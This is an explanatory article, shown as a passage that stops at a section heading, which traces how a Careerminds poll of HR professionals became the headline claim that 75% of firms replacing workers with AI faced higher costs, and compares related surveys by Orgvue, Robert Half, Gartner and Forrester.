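# The claim that 75% of companies that replaced workers with AI faced higher costs

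## What was reported in August 2026 and where the figure came from

In August 2026, business news sites circulated the claim that 75% of companies that replaced workers with artificial intelligence (AI) faced higher costs. On 21 August, Puri (2026) reported in *Companies Replaced Workers With AI*, on the news site IBTimes UK, that three in four organisations that had replaced employees with AI "found that the move cost more than it saved". The same month, People Matters, an Indian site for human resources (HR) managers, published *75% of businesses that replaced staff with AI ended up spending more*. The article gave the same percentage and added that 90% of those businesses would reverse the decision if they could. Both sites credited ZDNET, a technology news outlet, and described the underlying material only as industry data or industry findings.

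The headlines overstate the underlying numbers, which appear to come from Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), a post about a February poll of 600 HR professionals. Careerminds sells services to employers that are making layoffs. In its poll, 30.9% of organisations had spent more on bringing back eliminated roles than they had saved by cutting them, 42.4% broke even, and 26.7% ended up ahead. Getting to 75% requires adding the firms that broke even to those that spent more than they saved, which makes 73.3%, and then rounding up.

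### From a February poll to an August headline

Careerminds surveyed its respondents from 12 to 14 February 2026 and published the post on 19 February. One of the post's headings was "75% of organizations found AI redundancies cost more than they saved", and the three-way split appeared directly below it. The overstatement therefore began with Careerminds, and journalists could have caught it by reading the next paragraph.

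At first, the trade press was more interested in rehiring than in the 75% figure. HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* led with rehiring, reporting that two in three employers that had cut jobs because of AI were already refilling some of them. The Middle East edition of People Matters opened the same way. Both articles named Careerminds and gave the size and month of the poll.

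Careerminds' results, including the cost figure, circulated again in July in a press campaign. HCL Review's *1 in 3 Organizations Rehire for More than HALF of AI-Led Layoffs* reproduces the press text, which is the source of the fieldwork dates. CPA Practice Advisor, an accounting trade site, ran much the same text on 13 July as *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026). By then the heading above the cost results had changed to "75% of organizations found AI-driven layoffs cost their bottom line", again with the split underneath. Also in July, CERIAS (2026), the information security centre at Purdue University, left out the heading and reported the three outcomes separately. It described them as results for organisations that were rehiring, a narrower group than all organisations that had replaced people with AI.

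ZDNET published next, followed by the August stories. The link from ZDNET back to Careerminds is an inference, because Puri refers only to "new industry data" and People Matters names no survey. But Careerminds published 75% for cost and "nine in ten" for second thoughts, and the August stories have 75% and 90%. The sentence containing the 75% figure is also nearly the same, including the words "cost more than" and "saved". Round percentages are common in employer surveys, so one matching figure could be a coincidence, but two matches, one of them with similar wording, probably aren't. If the inference is right, ZDNET published some time between 19 February and 21 August, and the July campaign would explain why a winter poll was described as "new" in late summer. It would also mean that People Matters reported the same poll twice, once with its source and once without.

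The reported reasons for the higher costs are a weaker match for Careerminds' post. According to People Matters' summary of the ZDNET article, the savings were lost to monitoring and maintaining the AI tools, tuning the models, integrating them across departments and paying machine learning engineers. Careerminds' post mentions none of these expenses, apart from the complaint that AI needed more human oversight than planned, and its cost finding is about rehiring. ZDNET's writer may have taken the percentages from Careerminds and the explanation from elsewhere. ZDNET could also have used a different survey.

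On 3 September, a Chinese business site published Huxiu's article on the poll, *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), whose title means roughly that over half of the bosses who got carried away with AI layoffs now regret them. Huxiu named Careerminds and based its headline on another result, the 54.6% who complained that they had to supervise the AI more than planned. The page's summary dates the survey to 2025, but the article correctly says February 2026.

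### Four wordings and four different claims

Between February and August, the cost finding appeared in at least four wordings. They are similar but not equivalent, so a company that fits one may not fit another.

Suppose a firm saves $1 million a year in pay by cutting ten jobs. It has budgeted $300,000 for software, supervision and occasional rehiring, so it expects a net saving of $700,000. If those expenses reach $600,000 instead, replacing the workers costs more than expected, but the firm still saves $400,000. It breaks even if they reach $1 million and loses money only if they exceed that.

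| Wording | Who used it | What has to be true of a firm | Does a firm that broke even qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cost more than they saved" | Careerminds in February; Puri in August, with "it" for "they" | The costs of the replacement exceed the savings | No |
| "cost their bottom line" | HCL Review and CPA Practice Advisor, from the press text | Profit is lower than it would have been without the cuts | No |
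| "spent more money" | People Matters | Total spending went up | No |
| "more costly than expected" | The page summary of Puri's story | Costs exceed what the firm had planned for | Yes, if it had planned to save |

The first two are close. A company's bottom line is its profit, which stays the same if costs and savings cancel out. But "cost their bottom line" is vaguer, and a generous reader might take it to mean that the cuts failed to help profits, which was true of about 73% of the answers.

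"Spent more money" refers only to spending. A company can spend more after bringing in AI and still be better off if the system brings in enough extra business. In the example above, costs of $1.3 million against $1 million of saved pay would raise spending by $300,000, but $500,000 of new profit from faster service would more than cover the increase. Careerminds' published results don't cover revenue, so the poll can't show whether any of its firms were in that position.

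The loosest wording of the claim is the easiest to defend. If the August headlines had said that about three in four companies in the poll did not save money, they would have been accurate to within a point or two, although the result also depends on which companies answered. That wording counts companies that broke even, which were presumably disappointed, since most companies that cut jobs to save money expect to save some.

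Press coverage changed the meaning of the 90% figure more than that of the 75% figure. Careerminds found that 8.4% of respondents would repeat the restructuring unchanged, and counted everyone else as people who "would approach things differently". Half of the respondents (50.3%) wanted only selective changes, such as choosing different roles to cut. CPA Practice Advisor's July headline described this as regret. By August, People Matters was reporting that nine in ten businesses were ready to reverse the decision, although a manager who would have cut different roles is not asking to reverse the cuts.

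Some reports also misdescribed who took part. The HR Digest's *A Rehiring Crisis Has Hit Some Businesses* says all 600 respondents conducted AI-led layoffs. Careerminds had polled 600 people whose organisations had made layoffs of any kind, and 78.8% of them, or about 473, attributed those layoffs to technology such as AI. The press text also refers to "U.S. organizations", but the versions that reached readers in Britain and India left out that limit.

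In its August story, People Matters followed the 75% figure with a suggestion that companies do better with augmentation, which means keeping employees and giving them AI tools. The software handles repetitive tasks and drafts, while people make the important decisions. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, has promoted a similar idea called "people amplification", which *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) described in Fortune. Careerminds uses the example of the travel site Tripadvisor, where AI took over routine requests and support staff kept the difficult cases. The 75% figure is not evidence that augmentation is the better policy, although it may well be. Careerminds polled only people whose organisations had made layoffs, so it had no comparison group of companies that kept their staff and gave them AI tools.

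### What Careerminds sells

Careerminds is an outplacement firm, meaning that employers pay it to help the people they are laying off, typically with career coaching and finding the next job. According to the company profile at the end of the HCL Review text, it also offers job architecture (sorting a company's roles into levels and families), talent development, and one-to-one coaching in more than 80 languages. Amanda Augustine, the career expert whose comments accompany the results, is also the career expert for career.io and its related brands, including resume.io and TopResume, which serve job seekers.

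Careerminds earns money when other companies lay people off. It has no obvious reason to discourage layoffs, and in that respect its finding runs against its interest. But it benefits if employers believe that layoffs are risky and that they will botch them without expert help. Careerminds ends its post by arguing that organisations struggled because they made irreversible decisions without a full picture of what AI could do or what skills their people had. It then offers a product called Workforce Intelligence, which maps employees' skills and lets managers model a restructuring before committing to it. Those two main features match two of the answers that respondents could give about what would have helped them, which were more data on employees' skills (40.6%) and a way to test workforce changes hypothetically (33%).

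None of this shows that Careerminds made anything up. It published the split that weakens the claim in its heading, which it could have left out if it had wanted to mislead people. But Careerminds has something to sell, and it chose the questions, the answer options and the headings. The heading was repeated more widely than the questions or answer options.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

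An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut that an employer says it made because AI does the work or because the employer expects it to. Counts of these layoffs therefore rely on employers' stated reasons.

The best-known American count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that tallies the job cuts employers announce. For 2025 it attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI, or 4.5% of the total, according to Gadget Review's *The AI Boomerang*. That implies roughly 1.2 million announced cuts. Careerminds gives a much larger number in its post, more than 100,000 people out of work in a year because companies rushed to replace them with AI. The pace seems to have picked up since. By June 2026 the technology industry alone had recorded over 95,000 job cuts that year, nearly half of them attributed to AI, according to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting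 companies from the inside*. That is not far short of Challenger's AI figure for all industries in all of 2025, though the comparison is rough because the two tallies may follow different rules.

The Next Web also notes that such layoffs often come without clear evidence that an AI system took over the eliminated work. Employers can have other reasons for naming AI. *Fired by AI Rehired by Reality* (2026), a paper from the think tank Al Habtoor Research Centre, points mainly to investors. It argues that capital markets heavily rewarded visible headcount cuts at the peak of AI spending, and that announcing an AI layoff was an easy way for executives to look both modern and thrifty. The damage to quality and the loss of knowledge became apparent quarters later.

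There is little evidence that the stock market rewards such layoffs. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, put the average market reaction near zero. Executives may still be hoping for a share price gain that mostly doesn't happen. Ma also describes a simpler motive, which is that some firms cut staff to free up capital before they spend on AI. In those cases, nobody has yet shown that the AI can do the work of the people who left.

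Other cuts may have little to do with AI. Companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway because of, for example, weak sales or too much hiring in better years, a practice called "AI washing". The news site Forkast reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were using AI as a scapegoat in this way. Altman sells AI and has reason to play down the jobs it eliminates, so his remark warrants some caution, but Gartner's findings are consistent with it. In the survey that Angelo reported, 80% of companies had reduced their workforce, and the reductions were not associated with a higher return on investment (the gain relative to the amount spent). If companies cut jobs whether or not AI is paying off, AI's success can't explain all the cuts.

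In Challenger's count, AI accounts for 4.5% of job cuts, while 78.8% of Careerminds' respondents blamed technology such as AI for their layoffs. Part of the gap arises because Challenger counts jobs and Careerminds counts respondents, who could answer yes whether AI explained most of a large layoff or a small part of it. Part of it must come from the phrase "technological advancements", which would cover a new payroll system or self-service checkouts. HR staff may also tell a pollster things that their employers never announced. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* found that, across companies in general, only 14% of respondents reported an AI-driven reduction in 2026.

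Even so, a gap that wide suggests that Careerminds' "AI-led" group includes many layoffs where AI was only a minor reason or an excuse. Suppose a company cut 50 people because a large customer had left, told its staff that AI would cover the work, and then hired 30 of them back when orders recovered. The poll could easily count it as a company that replaced workers with AI and lost money. But the loss would have come from a badly timed layoff, and would be almost no evidence of whether AI can do those jobs for less.

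## What the Careerminds survey asked and found

Careerminds asked 600 HR professionals whether technology had prompted their organisations' layoffs in the previous 12 months, and how well the technology had then handled the work. It also asked how many of the roles the organisations had refilled, and how the cost of refilling them compared with the savings. The February post describes the answers but doesn't include the questions, so readers have to infer the wording from the results. The exact wording matters little for most of the findings, but the meaning of the cost result depends on what respondents thought they were comparing.

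### How many of the layoffs involved AI

About 473 respondents (78.8%) attributed layoffs to technology such as AI, and only they could report how an AI-attributed layoff had turned out. The July press text in HCL Review presented their share as 79% of recent layoffs being driven by technology, but the poll counted respondents, not layoffs.

Other surveys have produced very different figures. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), 22% of HR leaders cite pressure from AI and digital transformation as a driver of layoffs. Careerminds' own surveys also differ on what drives layoffs. Careerminds' *AI redefines layoff decisions, revealing a growing employer-employee gap* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 500 HR leaders at large American organisations, who named AI more often than market or industry trends as an influence on layoffs. Recruiting News Network's *Most HR leaders conducted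 serial layoffs within the past year, per survey* covers what appears to be a separate Careerminds survey of 600 people. In that survey, the biggest cause of job cuts was financial instability, followed by changing business priorities, market disruption and overstaffing left over from the pandemic.

Much of this difference probably comes from asking different questions. A manager can truthfully say that technology replaced some roles and also that the company cut jobs mainly because it was short of money. More managers will therefore say that technology replaced some roles than will say it was the main reason for the cuts.

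### Whether the technology could do the work

In the survey, 21.4% of respondents said AI had fully replaced the eliminated roles with no operational problems. Another 66.1% said it had successfully replaced some of the roles, but not all, and 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. In total, 87.5% reported that AI had taken over at least some of the roles, a better result than one would expect from the headlines about regret.

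People Matters' *AI layoffs backfire as 33% of companies lose critical skills and expertise* described the middle answer as AI replacing "only some tasks, not entire jobs", whereas Careerminds had written about roles. The difference affects costs. If a company eliminates 20 roles and AI fully covers 12 of them, the company needs eight people back. If AI covers 60% of the tasks in each of the 20 roles, somebody still has to do the other 40% of every job, and the company may struggle to divide that work among the remaining staff.

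The most common complaint, from 54.6%, was that the AI needed more human oversight than they had expected. Careerminds presents this as the share of companies that felt the layoffs "weren't worth it". That goes further than the complaint itself, because a company can underestimate the oversight needed and still save money. The published results don't include how many hours the oversight took or what it cost.

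The group that the 54.6% is a share of is also unclear. The figure accompanies a chart of reasons why AI layoffs fell short of expectations, so Careerminds may have asked only people who were disappointed. If those were the 78.4% who did not report a trouble-free replacement, the complaint came from about 43% of the whole AI group. Respondents could evidently choose several reasons, because the published shares add up to well over 100%. The other reasons included the loss of critical skills and expertise (32.9%), remaining staff who lacked the skills to fill the gap (28.1%) and, according to HCAMag, AI tools that underperformed (more than 20%).

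The loss of skills may have little to do with AI, since companies that lay off experienced people lose what those people know, whatever the reason for the layoffs. In the other Careerminds survey, where financial instability was the main cause of job cuts, more than a third of HR leaders also reported losing critical skills, as Recruiting News Network noted. That is about the same share as in the February poll.

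Many respondents thought their organisations could have kept some of the people they let go. 51.3% said that people in up to a quarter of the eliminated roles could have moved elsewhere in the organisation with the right support, and another 28.3% put the share between 26% and 50%. Yet 55.1% said nobody had formally discussed retraining or redeployment before the cuts. When Careerminds asked what would have led to better decisions, the most common answer was a clearer understanding of what AI could do (53.8%).

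### How many roles came back

More than a third of organisations (35.6%) had already refilled over half of the roles they had cut, and 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half. These two groups are the "two in three" in the early headlines. The remaining 31.7% had presumably refilled less than a quarter, or none.

Based on these bands, the average company had refilled between about 26% and 60% of its eliminated roles, depending on where each company fell within its band. At least two-fifths of the average company's cuts were therefore still in place at the time of the poll. Careerminds contrasts its result with a prediction by Forrester, a research firm, that companies would quietly reverse half of their AI-attributed layoffs by 2027. The two are compatible, since half is well within the range.

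The rehiring was quick. According to the post, 52.1% had rehired within six months and "a further 17.8%" within three, which would mean that about 70% had started refilling roles within half a year. Another 2.1% said they had waited over a year, which is odd because the layoffs were supposed to have happened in the previous 12 months. These ten or so people may have had an older layoff in mind or answered carelessly. They are too few to affect the other results, but it seems nobody checked the answers very closely.

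Rehiring after ordinary layoffs is common too. Nearly half of the respondents in the survey reported by Recruiting News Network said their organisations had rehired for up to a quarter of the roles they had cut within a year. Employers may well be more likely to regret layoffs they attribute to AI, and the February poll seems to show more roles being refilled, but some of that rehiring would have happened without AI.

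### The sum behind the 75%

Careerminds reported that 30.9% of companies spent more on rehiring than they had saved, 42.37% broke even, and 26.69% came out ahead. The 73.3% behind the headline combines the companies that lost money with those that broke even.

A publicist for an AI company could use the same method to add the firms that broke even to those that came out ahead, and announce that 69% of companies had recovered their costs. Both headlines would come from the same answers. Which way the result seems to point depends on how the headline groups the 42% of companies that said they neither gained nor lost.

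The two-decimal figures, 42.37% and 26.69%, make it possible to estimate how many people answered, because a group of a given size can produce only certain percentages. Among totals up to 600, only 236 and 472 can produce both figures. If 472 people answered, 200 of them make up 42.37% and 126 make up 26.69%, which leaves 146, or 30.9%.

| Outcome | Published share | People, if 472 answered | People, if 236 answered |
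|---|---|---|---|
| Rehiring cost more than the cuts had saved | 30.9% | 146 | 73 |
| Broke even | 42.37% | 200 | 100 |
| Came out ahead | 26.69% | 126 | 63 |

These counts are a reconstruction that Careerminds has not confirmed. The larger total, 472, is more likely than 236 because it is one short of the roughly 473 people who attributed layoffs to technology. The percentages for how well AI had replaced the roles also fit a group of 472, and one of them, 21.4%, is impossible in a group of 236.

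If 472 people answered, and Careerminds had picked them at random from all such companies, the 30.9% would have a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way, so the true share of companies that lost money would probably be between 27% and 35%. Sampling error is the difference that chance alone can make between a sample and its population. The 73.3% would have a similar margin, so rounding it up to 75% was a minor error compared with misdescribing it.

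Only 20 more respondents reported a loss than a gain, and that gap could also be due to chance. The difference is about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. Even on the most generous assumptions about the sample, the poll can't establish that losing money was more common than saving it.

### Which companies the cost result covers

Accounts of the survey differ on which group the percentages describe. CERIAS's *Invoice Enclosed* (2026) applies the three cost outcomes to "those rehiring". Recruiting News Network's *As AI layoff regret surges, will boomerang employees make a comeback* treats all 600 respondents as having made layoffs because of AI. In its own post, Careerminds mostly writes "organizations".

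Careerminds hasn't been consistent either about which group the 35.6% is a share of. In the press text, it was a share of companies that had made AI-led layoffs. Five days after the post, in the announcement of its Workforce Intelligence product, Careerminds (2026) described it as a share of companies that had made layoffs of any kind in the last year. The decimals don't show which description is right, because 35.6% is possible with a group of 472 but not 600, while 32.7%, apparently from the same question, is possible with 600 but not 472. Careerminds probably rounded one of the percentages wrongly, which is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the reconstructed counts.

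The cost finding could change completely depending on which organisations the percentage is based on. Suppose 472 organisations had made AI-attributed layoffs, but only 236 of them answered the question about rehiring costs. If 173 reported a loss or broke even, they would make up 73.3% of those who answered but only 37% of the companies that had replaced workers. The companies that didn't answer might have rehired nobody and kept their savings, or might not have known what rehiring cost.

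Some evidence supports this smaller base. All three reconstructed counts for the cost question are even, as are the three that fit the published answers on how quickly companies rehired (246, 84 and 10). A base of 236 would produce this pattern, while with a base of 472 it would happen by chance about once in 30 tries. But it would be a stranger coincidence if exactly half of the AI group had answered. And 236 is too few to be everyone who rehired, since about two-thirds of the group, or some 320 organisations, had refilled at least a quarter of their roles.

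If the base is 472, any company that had rehired nobody must be in one of the three cost outcomes, because they add up to 100%. Such a company had no rehiring costs, so it should have come out ahead. The 26.7% that came out ahead may therefore include both companies whose replacements worked well enough that they never needed to rehire and companies that hadn't started rehiring by February.

### What respondents were comparing

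According to Careerminds, the cost question compared what the organisation spent on bringing roles back with what it had saved by cutting them. That is narrower than the claim in the August headlines. To find out whether replacing workers with AI costs more than it saves, a survey would also have to cover the price of the software, the work of installing it, severance pay and the time staff spend checking the output. The published description of the result mentions none of these.

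If the comparison is taken literally, it is also hard for a company to lose money. Suppose a company cuts ten jobs that each cost it $60,000 a year, then refills six of them after six months. By the end of the year, it has saved $300,000 from the six months when all ten jobs were empty and $120,000 from the four that stayed empty. To end up worse off, it would have to spend more than $420,000 on bringing back six people, or more than $70,000 each, which exceeds the cost of the job for a full year.

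A company that reversed all ten cuts after three months would have saved only $150,000, and it would lose money if rehiring cost more than $15,000 a role. Companies that quickly reversed most of their cuts could therefore plausibly have lost money. But only 35.6% had refilled more than half of the roles. If companies that refilled fewer could hardly lose money on rehiring alone, nearly all of those that refilled more must have lost money for the figure to reach 30.9%. More likely, many respondents also counted other expenses, such as severance or the AI tools, or just gave a general impression of whether the exercise had been worthwhile.

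The large group that reported breaking even suggests the same thing. Two sums of money that result from different decisions are rarely equal, so "broke even" must mean something like "roughly the same". It is also the natural choice for someone who doesn't know. The three published answers add up to the total, so there is no sign of a "don't know" option, although many HR staff would have needed one.

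HR departments usually know what the company spends on recruitment, and they can look up the salaries of people who left. Software licences and computing bills tend to sit in other budgets. Calculating a net saving means putting all of these together, which is normally a job for the finance department. Some organisations don't even keep the narrower figures. The World Economic Forum limits one of its results to HR leaders "at organizations that track rehiring costs", which implies that others don't. (By coincidence that result is also 73%, but it refers to leaders who say that firing and rehiring costs more than moving people to other roles.)

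The cost result is therefore based on what respondents reported, not on company accounts. The HR managers had also made the layoffs themselves, so some may have wanted to defend them. Others may have opposed the cuts from the start and welcomed a chance to say so. Careerminds' results don't show which tendency was stronger.

However, Careerminds fairly points out that the result leaves out lost productivity, declining morale and the loss of institutional knowledge, a warning People Matters repeated. If respondents compared only rehiring costs with savings, a company that broke even on that comparison lost money once it paid for the AI and the people supervising it. The true share of companies that lost money would then be higher than 30.9%, and might even be close to 75%.

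Nobody measured the omitted costs, and the comparison also omits gains. A company whose service became faster or cheaper might have won business that HR never heard about. The layoffs were also less than a year old, so roles that stayed closed were still saving money. For the period the poll covers, the missing costs were probably larger than the missing gains, since companies pay for severance, software and disruption early on. The size of the difference is a guess, and it is even harder to estimate if respondents had already included some of those costs in their answers.

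### Would nine in ten reverse the decision?

The August claim in People Matters that 90% of businesses would reverse their decision appears to combine the 41.2% who said they would definitely approach the layoffs differently with the 50.3% who wanted only selective changes. The remaining 8.4% would have changed nothing.

Even for the 41.2%, a different approach could mean giving more notice, keeping a few experts or testing the software for longer. People Matters described this group as people who "would take a completely different approach", which still doesn't mean they wished they had made no cuts. The poll may include many managers who did wish that, but there is no way to count them from its results.

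The 8.4% is low partly because the answer combined two conditions. According to Careerminds, these respondents said that the restructuring had delivered what was promised and that they would repeat the process unchanged. A manager who got the promised savings but would have made a different choice about one role had to pick another answer.

The "nine in ten" figure is weak evidence of failure, because some respondents wanted changes even though their results were good. Since 21.4% said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems and only 8.4% would change nothing, at least 13% had a smooth replacement and still wanted to do something differently. If the same group answered the cost question, at least 18% came out ahead financially and also wanted changes.

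The answers also conflict in the other direction. On the larger base, 30.9% lost money but only 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. At least 18% of respondents therefore reported a financial loss while describing the replacement as a full or partial success. They may have expected the savings to arrive later, or cared about something other than cost. They may also have answered the two questions without considering whether their answers were consistent, as people in surveys often do.

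### Who the 600 respondents were

Neither the February post nor the methodology note in HCL Review explains how Careerminds found its respondents, gives the size or industry of their employers, or describes any attempt to make the sample resemble employers in general. The poll lasted three days, from a Thursday to a Saturday. Finding 600 people with this particular experience so quickly suggests that Careerminds used a commercial online panel, whose members sign up to answer surveys, often for payment. That would be normal for a poll of this kind.

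For comparison, CIPD, the British professional body for HR staff, published much more about a survey of employers in autumn 2025. YouGov, a polling company, questioned 2,019 senior HR professionals and decision-makers online over nearly four weeks. It then gave some answers more weight than others so that the results matched the mix of British employers by size, sector and industry. Careerminds itself disclosed more when it announced its November 2025 survey, specifying that it covered large organisations in the United States.

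The calculated margin of 4 points covers only chance error in a random sample, not bias from how respondents were recruited or who answered. If the invitation mentioned AI layoffs, people with a bad experience to report may have been keener to take part. Companies that replaced workers smoothly might also have had less reason to keep HR involved afterwards. Either could shift the results by more than 4 points, and polling more people the same way wouldn't correct it.

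A share of respondents may also differ greatly from a share of jobs or money. Unless Careerminds weighted the answers, an HR manager at a firm that cut three jobs counted as much as one at a firm that cut 3,000. If large employers saved money and small ones lost it, most companies in the poll could be worse off even though the group as a whole saved money, and the reverse is just as possible.

The country surveyed is also uncertain. The February post doesn't name one, and it uses both "layoffs" and "redundancies", the usual British word, which appears in the heading above the cost result. A British reader could easily assume the poll was British. The July press text places the companies in the United States and uses "layoffs" in its headings and results. Rules on notice and severance differ between Britain and the United States, so the cost of reversing a layoff would too.

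## Other surveys of employers that cut jobs because of AI

Commentators often cite the Careerminds poll together with two others, from the software company Orgvue and the staffing firm Robert Half. In July, CERIAS cited both after its account of rehiring costs. Orgvue found that 55% of firms that cut jobs for AI admitted making wrong decisions, and Robert Half found that 32% of American hiring managers had eliminated a role because of AI and later rehired for it. Orgvue asked about regret, Robert Half about rehiring, and Careerminds about money. A company can easily have one of these problems without the others, so the three figures don't confirm a single result.

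Survey questions about regret or rehiring don't measure whether cutting jobs saved a firm money. Suppose a firm cuts 100 jobs that each cost it $60,000 a year, then finds that only ten of those people understood an old billing system and rehires them at $80,000 each. It also pays $2 million a year for software and supervision. Its managers would probably tell a pollster that they had made wrong decisions and had rehired, yet the firm saves $3.2 million a year. A second firm cuts 100 jobs at the same salary, rehires nobody and is happy with the decision, but ends up $1 million a year worse off because its software, supervision and lost business come to $7 million.

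Gartner instead examined whether companies that had cut staff got a better return on investment (ROI) from their technology than companies that hadn't. The two groups can have equal returns whether both are making money or both are losing it.

Only a survey question about financial loss directly tests the claim in the August headlines. Rehiring is one of the expenses of cutting jobs, but the amount varies greatly. Employers' regret about the cuts is a poor guide to cost. A comparison of returns can show whether companies that cut jobs did better or worse than companies that kept them, but not whether the cuts paid for themselves.

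### Orgvue's survey of regret

*55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) comes from Orgvue, which sells software for planning a company's structure and staffing. The research firm Vitreous World questioned 1,163 executives and senior business leaders for it in February and March 2025. Respondents in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland worked at organisations with at least 2,000 "seats" (presumably employees), while the minimum was 500 in Australia, Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore. Of all respondents, 39% said they had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group admitted that they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies.

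The 55% is therefore a share of about 454 people. About 250 leaders, or 21% of everyone surveyed, had both cut jobs because of AI and admitted mistakes.

Orgvue's release doesn't give the survey question. A leader could agree that they made "wrong decisions about those redundancies" because they cut the right number of jobs but chose the wrong people, or because they wished the company had cut nobody. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* used a narrower meaning, reporting that 55% had called the cuts "the wrong decision". ITPro's *More than a third of UK tech leaders admit they’ve cut staff* described the result as an admission of haste and presented the eight-country figure as a finding about Britain. HR Dive, a trade site, specified which group the 55% was a share of and stayed close to Orgvue's wording.

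None of these versions mentions a loss of money. The leaders surveyed in early 2025 were also judging cuts they had made with AI from 2024 or earlier. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so those leaders' regrets may be a poor guide to how a layoff in late 2026 will turn out.

Orgvue's next annual report, *Human-first, machine enhanced* (2026), has a bleaker headline number, 78%, but it concerns AI projects, not layoffs. The report is also inconsistent about what the number measures. The summary says 78% of organisations have had projects fail or get stuck in pilot, while a later page says 35% of projects fail and 43% remain in pilot. These are different claims, since a company with nine successful projects and one failure would count towards the 78% of organisations. Orgvue also gives two different 2025 figures, 76% and 69%, for the share of leaders who expected to be taking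 full advantage of AI within the year. Such mistakes are common in marketing reports and are a reason to give little weight to the decimals and year-on-year changes.

Orgvue has an interest similar to that of Careerminds. Its software is for workforce design, and in the 2026 report it argues that well-known failures have "not been caused by technology but by poor or absent workforce design".

### The 55% that news sites credit to Forrester

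News articles also attribute the same regret figure to Forrester. In late 2025, ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* reported, citing Forrester, that 55% of companies that had cut staff in favour of automation regretted it. By August 2026, The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* was reporting, also citing Forrester, that 55% of employers regretted laying workers off for AI.

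The figure probably comes from Orgvue, which published the same percentage for the same base months before Forrester's report. ITPro gives no sample or survey date for Forrester's version, and *Predictions 2026*, Forrester's public summary of the report, doesn't include the figure.

Some evidence suggests that the two 55% figures come from separate surveys. ITPro cites Orgvue as separate research that points in the same direction. Forrester also runs surveys, and the same article quotes one in which 57% of respondents expected AI to increase employment. Forrester's full report, which is for clients, would presumably show where its figure came from. Until there is evidence of a separate Forrester sample, it is safer to count the two figures as one survey.

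Careerminds cited Forrester's forecast that companies will quietly reverse half of their AI-attributed layoffs. Forrester expects the jobs to return offshore or at lower wages. Its *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* raised the forecast slightly, to "over half". In February 2026, Gartner predicted that by 2027, half of the companies that attributed headcount reductions to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Gartner's figure is a share of companies rather than layoffs, so a company that cut 100 people and rehired one would count fully towards Gartner's prediction and hardly at all towards Forrester's.

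Both are analysts' predictions, so neither can confirm survey findings. TechSpot, a technology news site, listed them beside survey results in an article on the mounting evidence that companies had automated too quickly. Grouping them this way makes the evidence look more extensive than it is.

Forrester's point about wages matters for cost, though. If a company eliminates a $60,000 job, finds that the AI can't do it, and refills it overseas for $35,000, it still saves $25,000 a year in wages. A survey would record this as a rehire. If the new post had a different title, as Gartner expects, the respondent might not consider it the same role.

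### Robert Half and the roles that came back

Robert Half, which earns money when employers hire, surveyed more than 2,000 American hiring managers in 2026 about how AI was affecting their staffing. An outside research firm ran the survey, which covered organisations with ten or more employees. Fortune (2026) dated the survey to April, while Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, also in Fortune, dated it to July, perhaps because Robert Half published more of the results then.

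Robert Half has reported its main result both as a share of employers that cut jobs after implementing AI and as a share of all employers. *Navigating the AI era* reports that 32% of those "who eliminated positions after implementing AI" had since added them back. *The AI hiring paradox* reports that three in ten employers had eliminated positions after implementing AI and later restored them. TechSpot also gave the result as a share of all employers, citing figures that Robert Half had sent to the broadcaster CNBC.

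If the 32% applies to all 2,000 managers, more than 600 had cut roles for AI and then reversed the decision, and others must have cut roles without reversing it. This is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's finding that only 14% of respondents saw an AI-driven reduction in 2026. If McKinsey's 14% is right and 32% of those companies restored some roles, about 4.5% of all employers would have cut and rehired, which is about a seventh of what the wider wording implies.

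The narrower base is more likely to be correct. Hong used it, as did WPXI, a local television station that interviewed a Robert Half executive about the survey. Canadian HR Reporter also used it for a sister survey of 1,365 Canadian hiring managers, in which 34% of those who had eliminated positions after implementing AI had added back the same or very similar ones. TechSpot's earlier article gives a slightly lower American figure, 29%, for companies that refilled exactly the same roles. The rates were higher in finance (44%), HR (35%) and technology (32%).

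Managers gave several reasons for restoring the jobs:

| Reason for restoring a role | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace | 40% | 36% |
| Managing relationships | 39% | 37% |
| More business demand | 39% | 38% |
| More oversight and quality control than expected | 38% | 38% |

The third reason doesn't imply that AI failed, since a company that cut ten support jobs and refilled three because sales rose may have profited from both decisions. Canadian managers also cited uneven adoption of the tools (37%), disappointing productivity gains (35%) and burnout or strain among the remaining staff (33%). All of these problems cost money, but Robert Half's percentages only show why the roles returned. They don't measure what the problems cost or how the cost of restoring the roles compared with the savings.

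Orgvue's second survey, reported in *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026), deals more directly with cost. Watermelon Research questioned 300 HR managers in the United States for it in September 2025. Of the organisations that had made redundancies on the promise of AI savings, 32% had rehired staff. Orgvue writes in the release's subheading that they did so "because cost savings from AI didn't materialize", but doesn't make clear whether respondents chose that explanation or Orgvue supplied it. Lower savings than expected also don't mean that costs rose.

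Another weakness is that Orgvue doesn't publish how many of the 300 had cut jobs for AI savings. According to the same release, 74% of workforce reductions were mainly due to economic conditions or restructuring. If that's right, most of the 300 can't have cut jobs for AI savings. If 100 of them had, the 32% would have a sampling error of about 9 points either way. Of the companies that made layoffs, 23% had relied on general assumptions about what AI could do, without analysing the particular roles, which suggests some of the rehiring was avoidable.

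### Why Careerminds found so much more rehiring

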